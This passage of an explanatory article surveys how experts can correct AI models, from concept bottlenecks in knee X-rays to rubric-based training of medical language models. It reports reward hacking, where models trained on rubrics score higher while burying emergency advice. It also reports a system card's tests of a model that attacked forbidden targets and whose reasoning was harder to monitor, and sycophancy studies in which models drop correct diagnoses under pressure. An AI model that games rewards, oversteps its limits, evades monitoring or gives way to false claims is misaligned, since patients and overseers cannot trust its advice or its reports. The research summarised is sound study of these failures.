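| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction seems to lower accuracy by four points on the unaltered images, but the gel in those images still reveals which leaves are infected. These figures give healthy and infected leaves equal weight, so the original network's 50% in the last row is no better than guessing. The corrected network is clearly better for diagnosing leaves outside this laboratory.

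The network for ordinary colour images was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but no setting the researchers tried made it ignore the background completely. Stopping a network from using irrelevant features helps only if the data contain relevant ones it can use instead. The hyperspectral network had found useful differences in the leaf tissue mostly at wavelengths that a colour camera doesn't record.

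### Coloured patches in skin photographs

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tests a similar correction on a widely used collection of skin photographs, with 19,372 harmless lesions and 2,282 cancers. About half of the harmless-lesion photographs include a coloured patch, and none of the cancer photographs do. An ordinary network therefore learns to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

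Their method does not use gradients. It splits the network's raw score for an image into two parts,

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

where β is the contribution of the patch and γ is everything else. Training then adds a penalty for any contribution β other than zero. A gradient describes only the effect of a small change to the patch, whereas β is meant to capture the effect of the patch as a whole. It also takes much less computer memory.

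Rieger and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without patches. F1 here falls with both missed cancers and false alarms:

| Training method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training without the photographs that contain patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Penalty on the patch's contribution | 0.89 | 0.61 |

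The penalty on the patch's contribution gave the best results, but it did little better than discarding the photographs with patches, which requires no special method. The figures are averages of three training runs, which varied by almost as much as the two methods differed. A hospital with less data might still prefer the penalty, because it keeps all the photographs. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to train in small batches and try few settings.

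The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a patient with both a cancer and a patch. The dataset contains no such photograph, so these figures cannot show how many of those cancers the ordinary network or the corrected one would have missed. Pasting patches onto photographs of cancers would have been a more direct test.

Software, not a doctor, marked the patches by looking for areas whose colour differed substantially from typical white skin. On a patient with dark skin, the same software might mark the skin as a patch, and training would then penalise the network for using that skin. A dermatologist would need to check the marks on a varied sample of patients before anyone relied on them.

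### What marking an image cannot do

These methods correct the explanation on the assumption that the network's behaviour will follow. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a faithful explanation, and that researchers are still working on how to get one from a deep network. Even an exact gradient can be misleading. Suppose a network predicts a 5% chance of cancer when a patch is present, even if the patch is made slightly paler, but 60% when the patch is removed. The gradient at the patch is zero, so the penalty is also zero, although the prediction depends on the patch. A heat map based on the gradient would miss this problem, but removing the patch, as the leaf researchers did with the gel, would expose it.

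A mark also identifies a place in the image, and one place can have several properties. A box around a mole contains both its colour and its border. Rieger and colleagues demonstrated this difficulty with handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, compared with 10% for guessing, and the gradient penalty did not help. Penalising the contribution of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape, raised accuracy to 31%, but the network still relied heavily on colour. The glaucoma model that used the correct part of the eye but not the correct feature would be similarly hard to correct with a box.

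Marking images also takes time. If a radiologist needs 20 seconds to outline the irrelevant parts of an X-ray, 10,000 X-rays would take her about 56 hours. The leaf and skin studies avoided this work because simple software could find the gel or the patch in every image. A chest drain can lie in many positions, so someone might have to outline each one by hand.

Sometimes an expert can recognise a bad reason but can't say which parts of the image the network should use. For these cases, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of networks. The software marks the inputs the first network relied on most, then trains a second network with a penalty for relying on them. It repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and the expert then chooses the network with the best reasons. In the test with the grey squares, the second network already recognised the digits properly,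 though nobody had told the software that the squares were misleading. But some later networks went back to using the squares, so the expert would have to inspect every network.

### Predicting the findings before the diagnosis

A radiologist would not have to outline anything if the network reported its findings in her own terms. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a network in two parts:

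$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

The first part, g, turns an image x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, computes the answer ŷ from those scores alone, which makes them a bottleneck for information from the image. Training requires cases in which someone has recorded both the true concepts c and the true answer y.

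Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the concepts that radiologists recorded, and g learns separately to predict those concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from its predictions, including the mistaken ones. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\Big[\,L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

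where L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C the error in each concept, and λ how much the concepts count.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested bottleneck networks on 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The networks graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. The root-mean-square error was 0.42 grades with sequential or joint training, 0.44 with independent training, and 0.44 for an ordinary network with no concepts. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task, possibly because radiologists use the same findings when they assign the grade. In a second test, on photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck networks misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

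An ordinary network would be much harder to correct in this way after training. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the ten concepts out of its internal values, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck networks. Even when they could read a concept, they had no clear way to change it without changing others.

### Correcting one knee X-ray

Suppose the second part of the network simply adds up its findings, each scored from 0 to 3:

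$$\text{grade} = 0.1 + 0.5 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spur} + 0.2 \times \text{hardening}$$

These weights are invented, and Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for this step. The network scores a knee as having slight narrowing, a clear bone spur and slight hardening. A radiologist sees from the X-ray that the "spur" is an artefact of the image, so she changes that score to zero.

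| | Narrowing | Spur | Hardening | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's findings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6, rounded to 2 |
| After her correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8, rounded to 1 |
| The same correction in a knee with severe narrowing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.8, rounded to 2 |

The model still weighs everything else, as it did when the loan officer removed the job deduction from one application, so the knee with severe narrowing stays at grade 2. The correction applies only to this X-ray and doesn't change g, so the model will find the same false spur in the next X-ray with a similar artefact. Koh and colleagues leave open how a network could learn from these corrections.

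In the experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Software, not a radiologist, made the corrections by replacing the network's scores with the recorded values. It always started with the concepts whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays.

Those recorded values may have helped more than a radiologist's corrections would. The original study recorded most of the ten findings only for patients whose X-rays met the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. So, except for joint narrowing, a value above zero also meant that radiologists had found arthritis in that patient, perhaps in the other knee or in a later year. A radiologist correcting a finding from one X-ray would not normally know that. Koh and colleagues suggest that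 a radiologist and the network together might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would require studies with people.

A bottleneck may also make a network rely less on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck networks. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. But a network can also learn the concepts themselves through shortcuts. If every patient with a bone spur had been X-rayed at the same hospital, a network could learn to predict "spur" from that hospital's label in the corner of the image.

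### Information hidden in a concept score

A concept score can also contain information that has nothing to do with its name, a problem known as leakage. Suppose radiologists record a bone spur as present (1) or absent (0), but the network's score can be any number in between. Joint training rewards correct grades as well as correct concepts. If λ is small, the network could learn to give a score of 0.7 to knees with a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.9 to knees with a spur and severe arthritis. A radiologist would read both scores as "spur present", while the second part of the network could use the difference between them to work out the grade:

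$$\text{grade} = 5 \times \text{score} - 2.5, \qquad \text{so } 0.7 \to 1 \;\text{ and }\; 0.9 \to 2$$

If the radiologist correctly confirms the spur in the mild case and changes its score from 0.7 to 1, the predicted grade rises from 1 to 2.5, which is wrong. The hidden information could come from anything in the image that predicts severity, including a shortcut, and she could not see it because the screen shows only a plausible finding.

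Leakage may have occurred in one of Koh and colleagues' tests. When they set λ to 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight, replacing the network's concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error in the grade. They attribute this to poor alignment between the scores and the true concepts. Leakage would produce that result, but so would inaccurate concept scores.

Independent training prevents the second part from learning such a code, because that part is trained only on the values that radiologists recorded. In the knee experiment, this method gave the lowest error once all ten concepts had been replaced, but its error was slightly higher than that of the other methods when nobody corrected anything. A hospital that expects its radiologists to check the findings has good reason to accept that small loss. Rounding every score to a value a radiologist could have recorded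 would also remove the decimals, but the scores could then no longer indicate uncertainty about a finding.

Leakage reduces a network's training error more when the list of concepts leaves out something important. Koh and colleagues consider adding a direct path from the image to the answer to supply what is missing. This could improve accuracy, but it would undermine corrections. If a radiologist deleted a false spur from the list, the direct path might still respond to the artefact that produced it.

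Accurate concept scores do not guarantee that corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues simplified the second part of the network, which predicts the grade from the concepts, accuracy before any corrections stayed about the same, but correcting concepts helped less, and they could not explain why. A hospital should therefore test the corrections before radiologists start using them. It could enter the right findings for a few hundred X-rays with known grades and check whether the network's errors shrink.

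### Fraud analysts who recorded their reasons

In the knee experiment, each correction affected only one X-ray, whereas JOEL, a fraud-detection network, learns from experts' reasons. It predicts whether an online payment is fraudulent and which of 12 concepts apply to it, such as "suspicious delivery" or "good customer history" (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020, *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*). An analyst reviews the payment, decides whether to accept it and selects the concepts that explain the decision. JOEL then trains on both the decision and the concepts, minimising the sum of its errors on the two.

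A new network needs far more examples than analysts can label. The retailer in the study had 9.3 million past payments and an older system of fraud rules, so the researchers used about 300 associations to link those rules to the concepts. For example, if a customer had tried several cards in a week, the software labelled the payment "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". JOEL learned these automatic labels well, with an average AUC of 0.84 on later payments.

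Three fraud analysts then labelled 1,561 payments by hand. On the 561 kept for testing, JOEL's average AUC was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The old rules were apparently a poor guide to the reasons analysts gave for their decisions. After JOEL trained on the analysts' labels for the other 1,000 payments, the average rose to 0.61. Balayan and colleagues report this 0.07 gain as a 13.57% improvement, relative to the earlier average.

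| Concept | AUC before the analysts' feedback | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Eight concepts improved and four got worse. "Suspicious items" alone accounts for nearly half of the average gain. After the feedback, four concepts still had an AUC below 0.5, which means JOEL tended to give them higher scores on payments where the analysts had not selected them. Three of these four are reasons to accept a payment, so an analyst who trusted their scores could be reassured about the wrong customers.

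Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have understood some concepts differently, and propose training only on feedback that several analysts agree on. This would remove some noise, but it would also discard the knowledge of an analyst who notices something the others miss. In a small preliminary test, the three analysts were correct about 60% to 64% of the time, so their labels were not a reliable standard for the network to learn from.

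JOEL predicted analysts' reasons better after the feedback, but Balayan and colleagues do not report whether it also detected more fraud. They acknowledge that a network can predict a concept without using its meaning to reach the decision. An analyst who changes JOEL's prediction of "suspicious delivery" therefore can't be sure that the fraud score depended on it.

### Steering a search for similar tissue

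Pathologists have used concepts to redirect a network without retraining it. When they are unsure how severe a cancer is, they often look for tissue from earlier patients that resembles their sample. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a search tool developed at Google that finds images of such tissue automatically. A neural network turns each image into 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates, and SMILY returns the images whose coordinates are closest to those of the pathologist's sample.

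The most similar images overall may not be the most useful ones. One pathologist who helped design the tool wanted to be able to point to a gland and say "that's the thing!" Another feature, such as inflammation, might matter at one stage of a diagnosis and be a distraction at the next. SMILY therefore lets the pathologist refine the search in three ways:

| Refinement | What the pathologist does | What the software does |
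|---|---|---|
| By region | Draws a box around part of the image, such as one gland | Searches with that part alone, among image sections of a similar size |
| By example | Selects search results that show the right pattern | Averages their coordinates and searches from that point |
| By concept | Moves a slider for a feature such as fused glands | Shifts the sample's coordinates towards images with more or less of that feature |

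For the sliders, people first mark some images that show a concept. A simple classifier then finds the direction *v* in which the coordinates change as the concept becomes more prominent. If the sample is at *q* and the pathologist moves the slider by an amount *a*, the new search starts from

$$q' = q + a\,v$$

Suppose each image had two coordinates instead of 128, with the sample at (2, 1) and two stored images at (3, 1) and (2, 3). The first image is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 2. If "fused glands" corresponds to the direction (0, 1) and the pathologist moves the slider by 1.5, the search starts from (2, 2.5). The second image is now 0.5 away and the first is about 1.8 away, so the search returns the second image first.

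A refinement doesn't change the network or the stored coordinates, so it affects only the current search. That suits this task because what counts as similar depends on the pathologist's question. It also limits the damage from a bad refinement, which the pathologist can undo by moving the slider back.

In two evaluations, pathologists found more useful images with the refinement tools than with a conventional interface. They also trusted the algorithm more and preferred the new tool. Their diagnostic accuracy did not fall. Without a gain in accuracy, the extra trust is not clearly a benefit. But the pathologists also used the refinements to test the algorithm and to work out whether a surprising result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. For example, if a pathologist expects fused glands and moving that slider still returns images without them, the slider may not work for this tissue,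 or she may need to look at her sample again.

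## How can an expert correct the reasoning of a language model?

A physician or credit analyst can correct a language model by typing what is wrong in ordinary sentences, whereas a pathologist steering an image search needs sliders built for the purpose. How long the correction lasts depends on whether it goes into the conversation, into documents the model reads before it answers, or into the model's weights.

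| Route | What the expert supplies | What changes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting or editing | A remark, or a new version of one step | The text of one conversation | Until the conversation ends, or less |
| Adding to what the model reads | A guideline, a past correction or a worked case | The text that comes with each relevant question | As long as the text stays in the collection and the software finds it |
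| Training on expert reasoning | Written or corrected answers | The weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Training with a rubric as the reward | A list of criteria with points | The weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |

### Editing a step or a draft

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from all the text before it. If it writes a chain of thought first, it computes the answer partly from that chain. Changing a step in the chain can therefore change everything the model writes after it.

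*Co-CoT* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model numbers its steps and asks whether the user wants to edit any. If the user revises step 2, the model rewrites the steps that depend on it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead displays the chain as a hierarchy of topics and lets people add or delete considerations. The study's 16 participants quickly spotted and interrupted mistaken reasoning, but the tasks were general decisions, not clinical ones.

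These edits may not even last for the whole conversation. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a platform where users can edit only the latest chain of thought, which locks once they edit it or ask another question. The designers wanted to prevent a rewritten early step from contradicting later answers that relied on it. After an edit, the model works only from the question and the edited chain. If a physician mentioned an allergy earlier in the conversation and the chain doesn't include it, she has to add it again.

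The most informative study of physicians' edits, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients but leaves all medical advice to a physician. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan. The physician reads the finished drafts alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

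Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Twenty experienced physicians then edited the resulting drafts without knowing who or what had produced them, and other physicians rated the results.

The overseeing physicians thought an average of 40% of the sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically. But their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' drafts and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

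One reason may be that g-AMIE's drafts left less to improve. An automated grader found that g-AMIE listed the right condition first in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians. The overseers also shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, sometimes by deleting its justification for the diagnoses, which could have lowered the ratings even when the diagnosis stayed the same. Other edits removed invented details or added a missing instruction to escalate the patient's care. Vedadi and colleagues caution that their set-up was unfamiliar and probably understates what clinicians can do. Each edit applied to only one patient, so g-AMIE could have repeated the mistake in the next scenario.

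### Changing what the model reads

A hospital can make a correction last longer by storing it and adding it to the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. Since a model can't read every stored document for each question, software usually retrieves the few that most resemble the new case.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* describes a system that shows a language model examples of expert reasoning instead of training it. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built the system, CaBot, from an existing model and more than 6,000 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert explains to colleagues how he or she would diagnose a difficult patient. For each new case, CaBot retrieves the two most similar conferences and instructs the model to imitate the experts' discussions. The model can also search 1.6 million abstracts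 of medical papers up to 25 times.

Five internal medicine physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and tried to tell which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 judgments, far worse than guessing. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification and citations.

It is easier to show that a model sounds like an expert than that it reasons like one. CaBot answered 81% of text-only benchmark questions correctly, compared with 76% for its underlying model, OpenAI's o3. But CaBot could also search the literature, so the gain may not come from the experts' examples. In a test on 72 patients whom earlier doctors had failed to diagnose, CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 cases. For most of these patients, the reference answer was only a suggested diagnosis. In a subset of 26 cases where the referral letter did not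 mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in eight.

The software also has to retrieve a stored correction for the right cases. Suppose a hospital stores the note "asthma patients in our records survived pneumonia because they got prompt intensive care". The software might retrieve it for a patient whose file mentions asthma but not for one whose file mentions only an inhaler. But the hospital can delete a mistaken note in seconds, which is much easier than undoing a change to the model's weights.

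A model may contradict correct information even when it is in the prompt. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put the verified answer to a medical question into the prompt and had a simulated user make a false claim. When the user made the claim along with the question, the verified answer reduced the share of responses that endorsed the claim from 3.7% to 1.3%. When the user made the claim after the model had already answered correctly, the share fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. Putting a guideline in the prompt may therefore do little to prevent a model from endorsing false claims once a user starts arguing with it.

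### Training on what experts write

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on example answers. For a question *x* and an expert's answer made up of the words w₁ to w_T, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(w_t \mid x,\, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the expert's next word. A word to which the model gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 50% adds 0.7. Training adjusts the weights so that the expert's words become more likely, and the effect extends to questions that nobody wrote an answer for.

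The formula doesn't weight words by their importance. If a physician corrects "asthma lowers the risk" to "asthma raises the risk" in a 200-word explanation, the corrected word contributes one term out of 200, though a large one if the model strongly expected "lowers". The model learns her style as well as her medical knowledge from the other 199 words. To emphasise the correction, the developer would need many examples that depend on the same point.

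CARF, the model for screening scientific articles, comes close to this approach because its training examples include experts' notes on faulty reasoning. There seems to be little other direct evidence on corrected reasoning. Researchers have more often trained models on experts' finished answers, which worked less well than training with a rubric in one comparison on health questions.

### Rewarding answers that meet a rubric

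Writing a full answer to every question takes an expert a long time. An expert can instead write a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain or avoid. A second language model, the grader, can then use the rubric to mark any number of answers. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part, and that each of the 48,562 criteria is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for harmful content.

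HealthBench is a test, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model. They apply reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The reward for an answer ŷ to a question *x* is the share of the available points that it earns:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

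Here w_j is the weight of criterion *j*, and c_j is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In a variant that did better overall, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways to train a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, then tested it on 1,000 others:

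| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's rating, with no rubric or model answer | 23.9% |
| A grader's rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

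The scores in the last two rows are close enough to suggest that experts need not write every criterion themselves, since software may be able to produce the rubric from a good reference answer. However, the comparison favours the rubric methods because HealthBench itself scores answers by rubric. Imitation also did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), where training on example answers raised another small model's HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, though its score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

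### How a model can score well and answer badly

Adding up points allows an answer to make up for a serious omission with minor extras. In this invented rubric, a man writes that he has crushing chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tells him it may be a heart attack | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms to watch for | 5 | No | Yes |
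| Lists risk factors | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests questions for his doctor | 4 | No | Yes |
| **Total out of 27** | | 14 (52%) | 17 (63%) |

Training on these two answers would make the model more likely to leave out the ambulance. The physician who wrote the rubric gave the ambulance criterion by far the most points, but the other four criteria together are worth more and are easier to meet.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result. Training with summed points raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another answer,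 the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length alone did not explain the drop. Grouping the criteria helped. In the invented rubric, the first two rows would form an urgent group worth 14 points, and the other three a background group worth 13. If an answer earns a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, the short answer still gets 52%, but the long one drops to 48%.

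Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. This method raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The HealthBench score rose to 35.0. A language model did all the grading, so clinicians might judge the answers differently.

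The grader can also be at fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked a weak grader against three stronger ones while training a model on medical tasks. Early on, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited, and this share later rose to 65%. The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even then, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who did not see it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less often factually correct.

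A model that outscores physicians on a rubric therefore doesn't necessarily give better advice. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, scored 59.0 on the company's HealthBench Professional benchmark, while physicians' own answers scored 43.7. The model may have given better advice, or it may have covered more of the items on the rubric.

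Finance has expert rubrics too. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 finance and law tasks, with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A separate group of experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Under some finance criteria, answers earn points for showing their working in a way an auditor could follow. Akyürek and colleagues found that models sometimes reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. In November 2025, the best model scored 0.51 out of 1 on the finance tasks, but newer models may do better.

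PRBench grades models but does not test what happens when a practitioner corrects one. Studies that test this for language models in finance are hard to find, as are measurements of how often these models change a correct answer after an analyst's mistaken objection. A bank would have to extrapolate from the medical results or run its own trial.

### Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

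A physician who corrects a written step assumes that the model used that step to reach its answer. The model may not have used it, just as JOEL, the fraud-detection network, could predict an analyst's reason without using it to detect fraud. In the experiment with radiologists, GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation, so it probably based the diagnosis on something else.

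OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a newer reason for doubt. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could do far more tasks than its predecessors under the same restriction. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may also write steps it doesn't need. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains than earlier models had. It also reports that the chain is substantially harder to monitor, meaning that it reveals misbehaviour less often.

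OpenAI used these tests to look for behaviour such as sabotage, often after telling the model to evade detection. The tests do not show that Astra's explanations of a diagnosis are false. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so its reasoning should still be readable on tasks it cannot do without writing out the steps.

Even when a reasoning step is relevant, the model may not act on it. The system card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Astra worked on simulated hacking tasks with limits on what it was allowed to attack. In the subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra's chain of thought always considered those limits, but the model often attacked forbidden targets anyway. Astra may have recognised that the targets were simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret.

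A direct way to find out whether a step matters is to alter it, let the model continue from the altered text, and see whether the answer changes. In an invented case, a woman has sharp chest pain when she breathes in, and her record mentions a swollen left calf. The model writes:

1. The pain is sharp and worse on breathing in.
2. The swollen calf suggests a blood clot in the leg.
3. Part of the clot has probably travelled to the lung, so the diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

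The patient's physician knows that her calf has been swollen since an operation ten years ago. He changes step 2 to "The swelling is old and does not suggest a new clot". The model rewrites step 3 as "Pain on breathing in still fits a clot in the lung" and again diagnoses pulmonary embolism.

The unchanged diagnosis has several possible explanations, which a single attempt can't separate. Researchers could run each version of the text 100 times and count how often the model puts pulmonary embolism first. The table shows what they might find with three different models:

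| Text the model continues from | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Step 2 reworded with the same meaning | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Step 2 corrected | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Step 2 and the patient's record corrected | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Model A uses the step. After the correction it answers pulmonary embolism less often, but that is still its most frequent answer, so a physician who tried the correction once would probably see no change. Model B takes the swelling directly from the record, not from its written reasoning. Correcting that reasoning therefore has no effect, but adding the date of the operation to the record changes the diagnosis. Model C's diagnosis does not depend on the calf. The chest pain may be enough to justify it, or it may depend on something the model never wrote down. The physician would have to alter other facts to find out which.

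The second row is a control. If rewording alone changed the answers, a change after the correction would be weak evidence that the correction caused it. A hospital could run this kind of test on a few dozen past cases before asking physicians to edit chains of thought.

### When the expert is wrong

A model can also accept a correction too readily. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. Ping and colleagues measured it in five openly available models, using 500 medical questions and 1.2 million trials. Half of the trials resembled a correction. In these, the model answered before seeing any false claim, and the researchers kept only the cases in which it was right. A simulated user then objected with a false claim, saying they were a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. A licensed physician had checked that the claims were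 false.

The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 9.0% of the trials with a supposed physician and 5.1% of those with a layperson. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of this were 2.62 times as high with a physician as with a layperson. One model changed its correct answer in 20.8% of the physician trials, and another did so in 0.5%.

The models gave in to these objections less often when the user cited several fabricated sources (5.7% of trials) than when the user offered no evidence (8.7%). Fabricated evidence had the opposite effect when it came with the original question, perhaps because the models then used less of their written reasoning to evaluate it. After an objection, the models tended to give in when their reasoning returned to their first answer, though the reasoning may not have caused the reversal. An expert with a sound objection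 should probably explain the reason for it, so that the model has something to check besides the expert's job title.

Newer commercial models also give in, at least to patients. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases and then face a simulated patient who insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding new facts. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one, the average was 32.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of these conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient insisted on a disease that the researchers had made up, Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, adopted it in 50% of conversations.

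When simulated patients suggested a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis could have been wrong. But patients who expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease, prompted changes in the leading diagnosis more often than most of those who named one. So if a physician asks "Are you sure?" and the model changes its answer, the physician learns very little about whether the first answer was right.

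Developers can reduce the problem. MedGemma, a version of Gemma-3-27B with further medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, compared with 79.2% for the original model. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that larger models resisted pressure better than small ones. It tested five increasing levels of pressure, the last citing a named doctor's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still gave way occasionally.

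The rates also depend on how long the argument goes on. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) counts a failure if a model that started with the right diagnosis gives a wrong one at any later turn. If each objection independently had a 5% chance of making a model abandon a correct answer, five objections would overturn about 23% of its correct answers.

A model that never changed its position would be no better, because it would reject good corrections along with bad ones. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives the lowest of its five scores to a model that immediately abandons its evidence when a user disagrees. A model that keeps its position but does not explain what is wrong with the user's suggestion gets a 3. To get the highest score, a model must explain the clinical basis for the disagreement without giving in or becoming rigid.

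Suppose physicians object to 100 answers, and in each case either the physician or the model is right. The physicians are right in 60:

| How the model responds | Right objections accepted | Wrong objections resisted | Correct answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Never gives way | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Accepts 90% of right objections and 20% of wrong ones | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 86 |

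If a model always accepts physicians' objections, discussion works no better than letting physicians override the model. Discussion is useful only if the model can distinguish good objections from bad ones. Real physicians are often right, but Ping and colleagues tested only false claims, so their results can't show whether the extra weight that models give to physicians does more harm than good.

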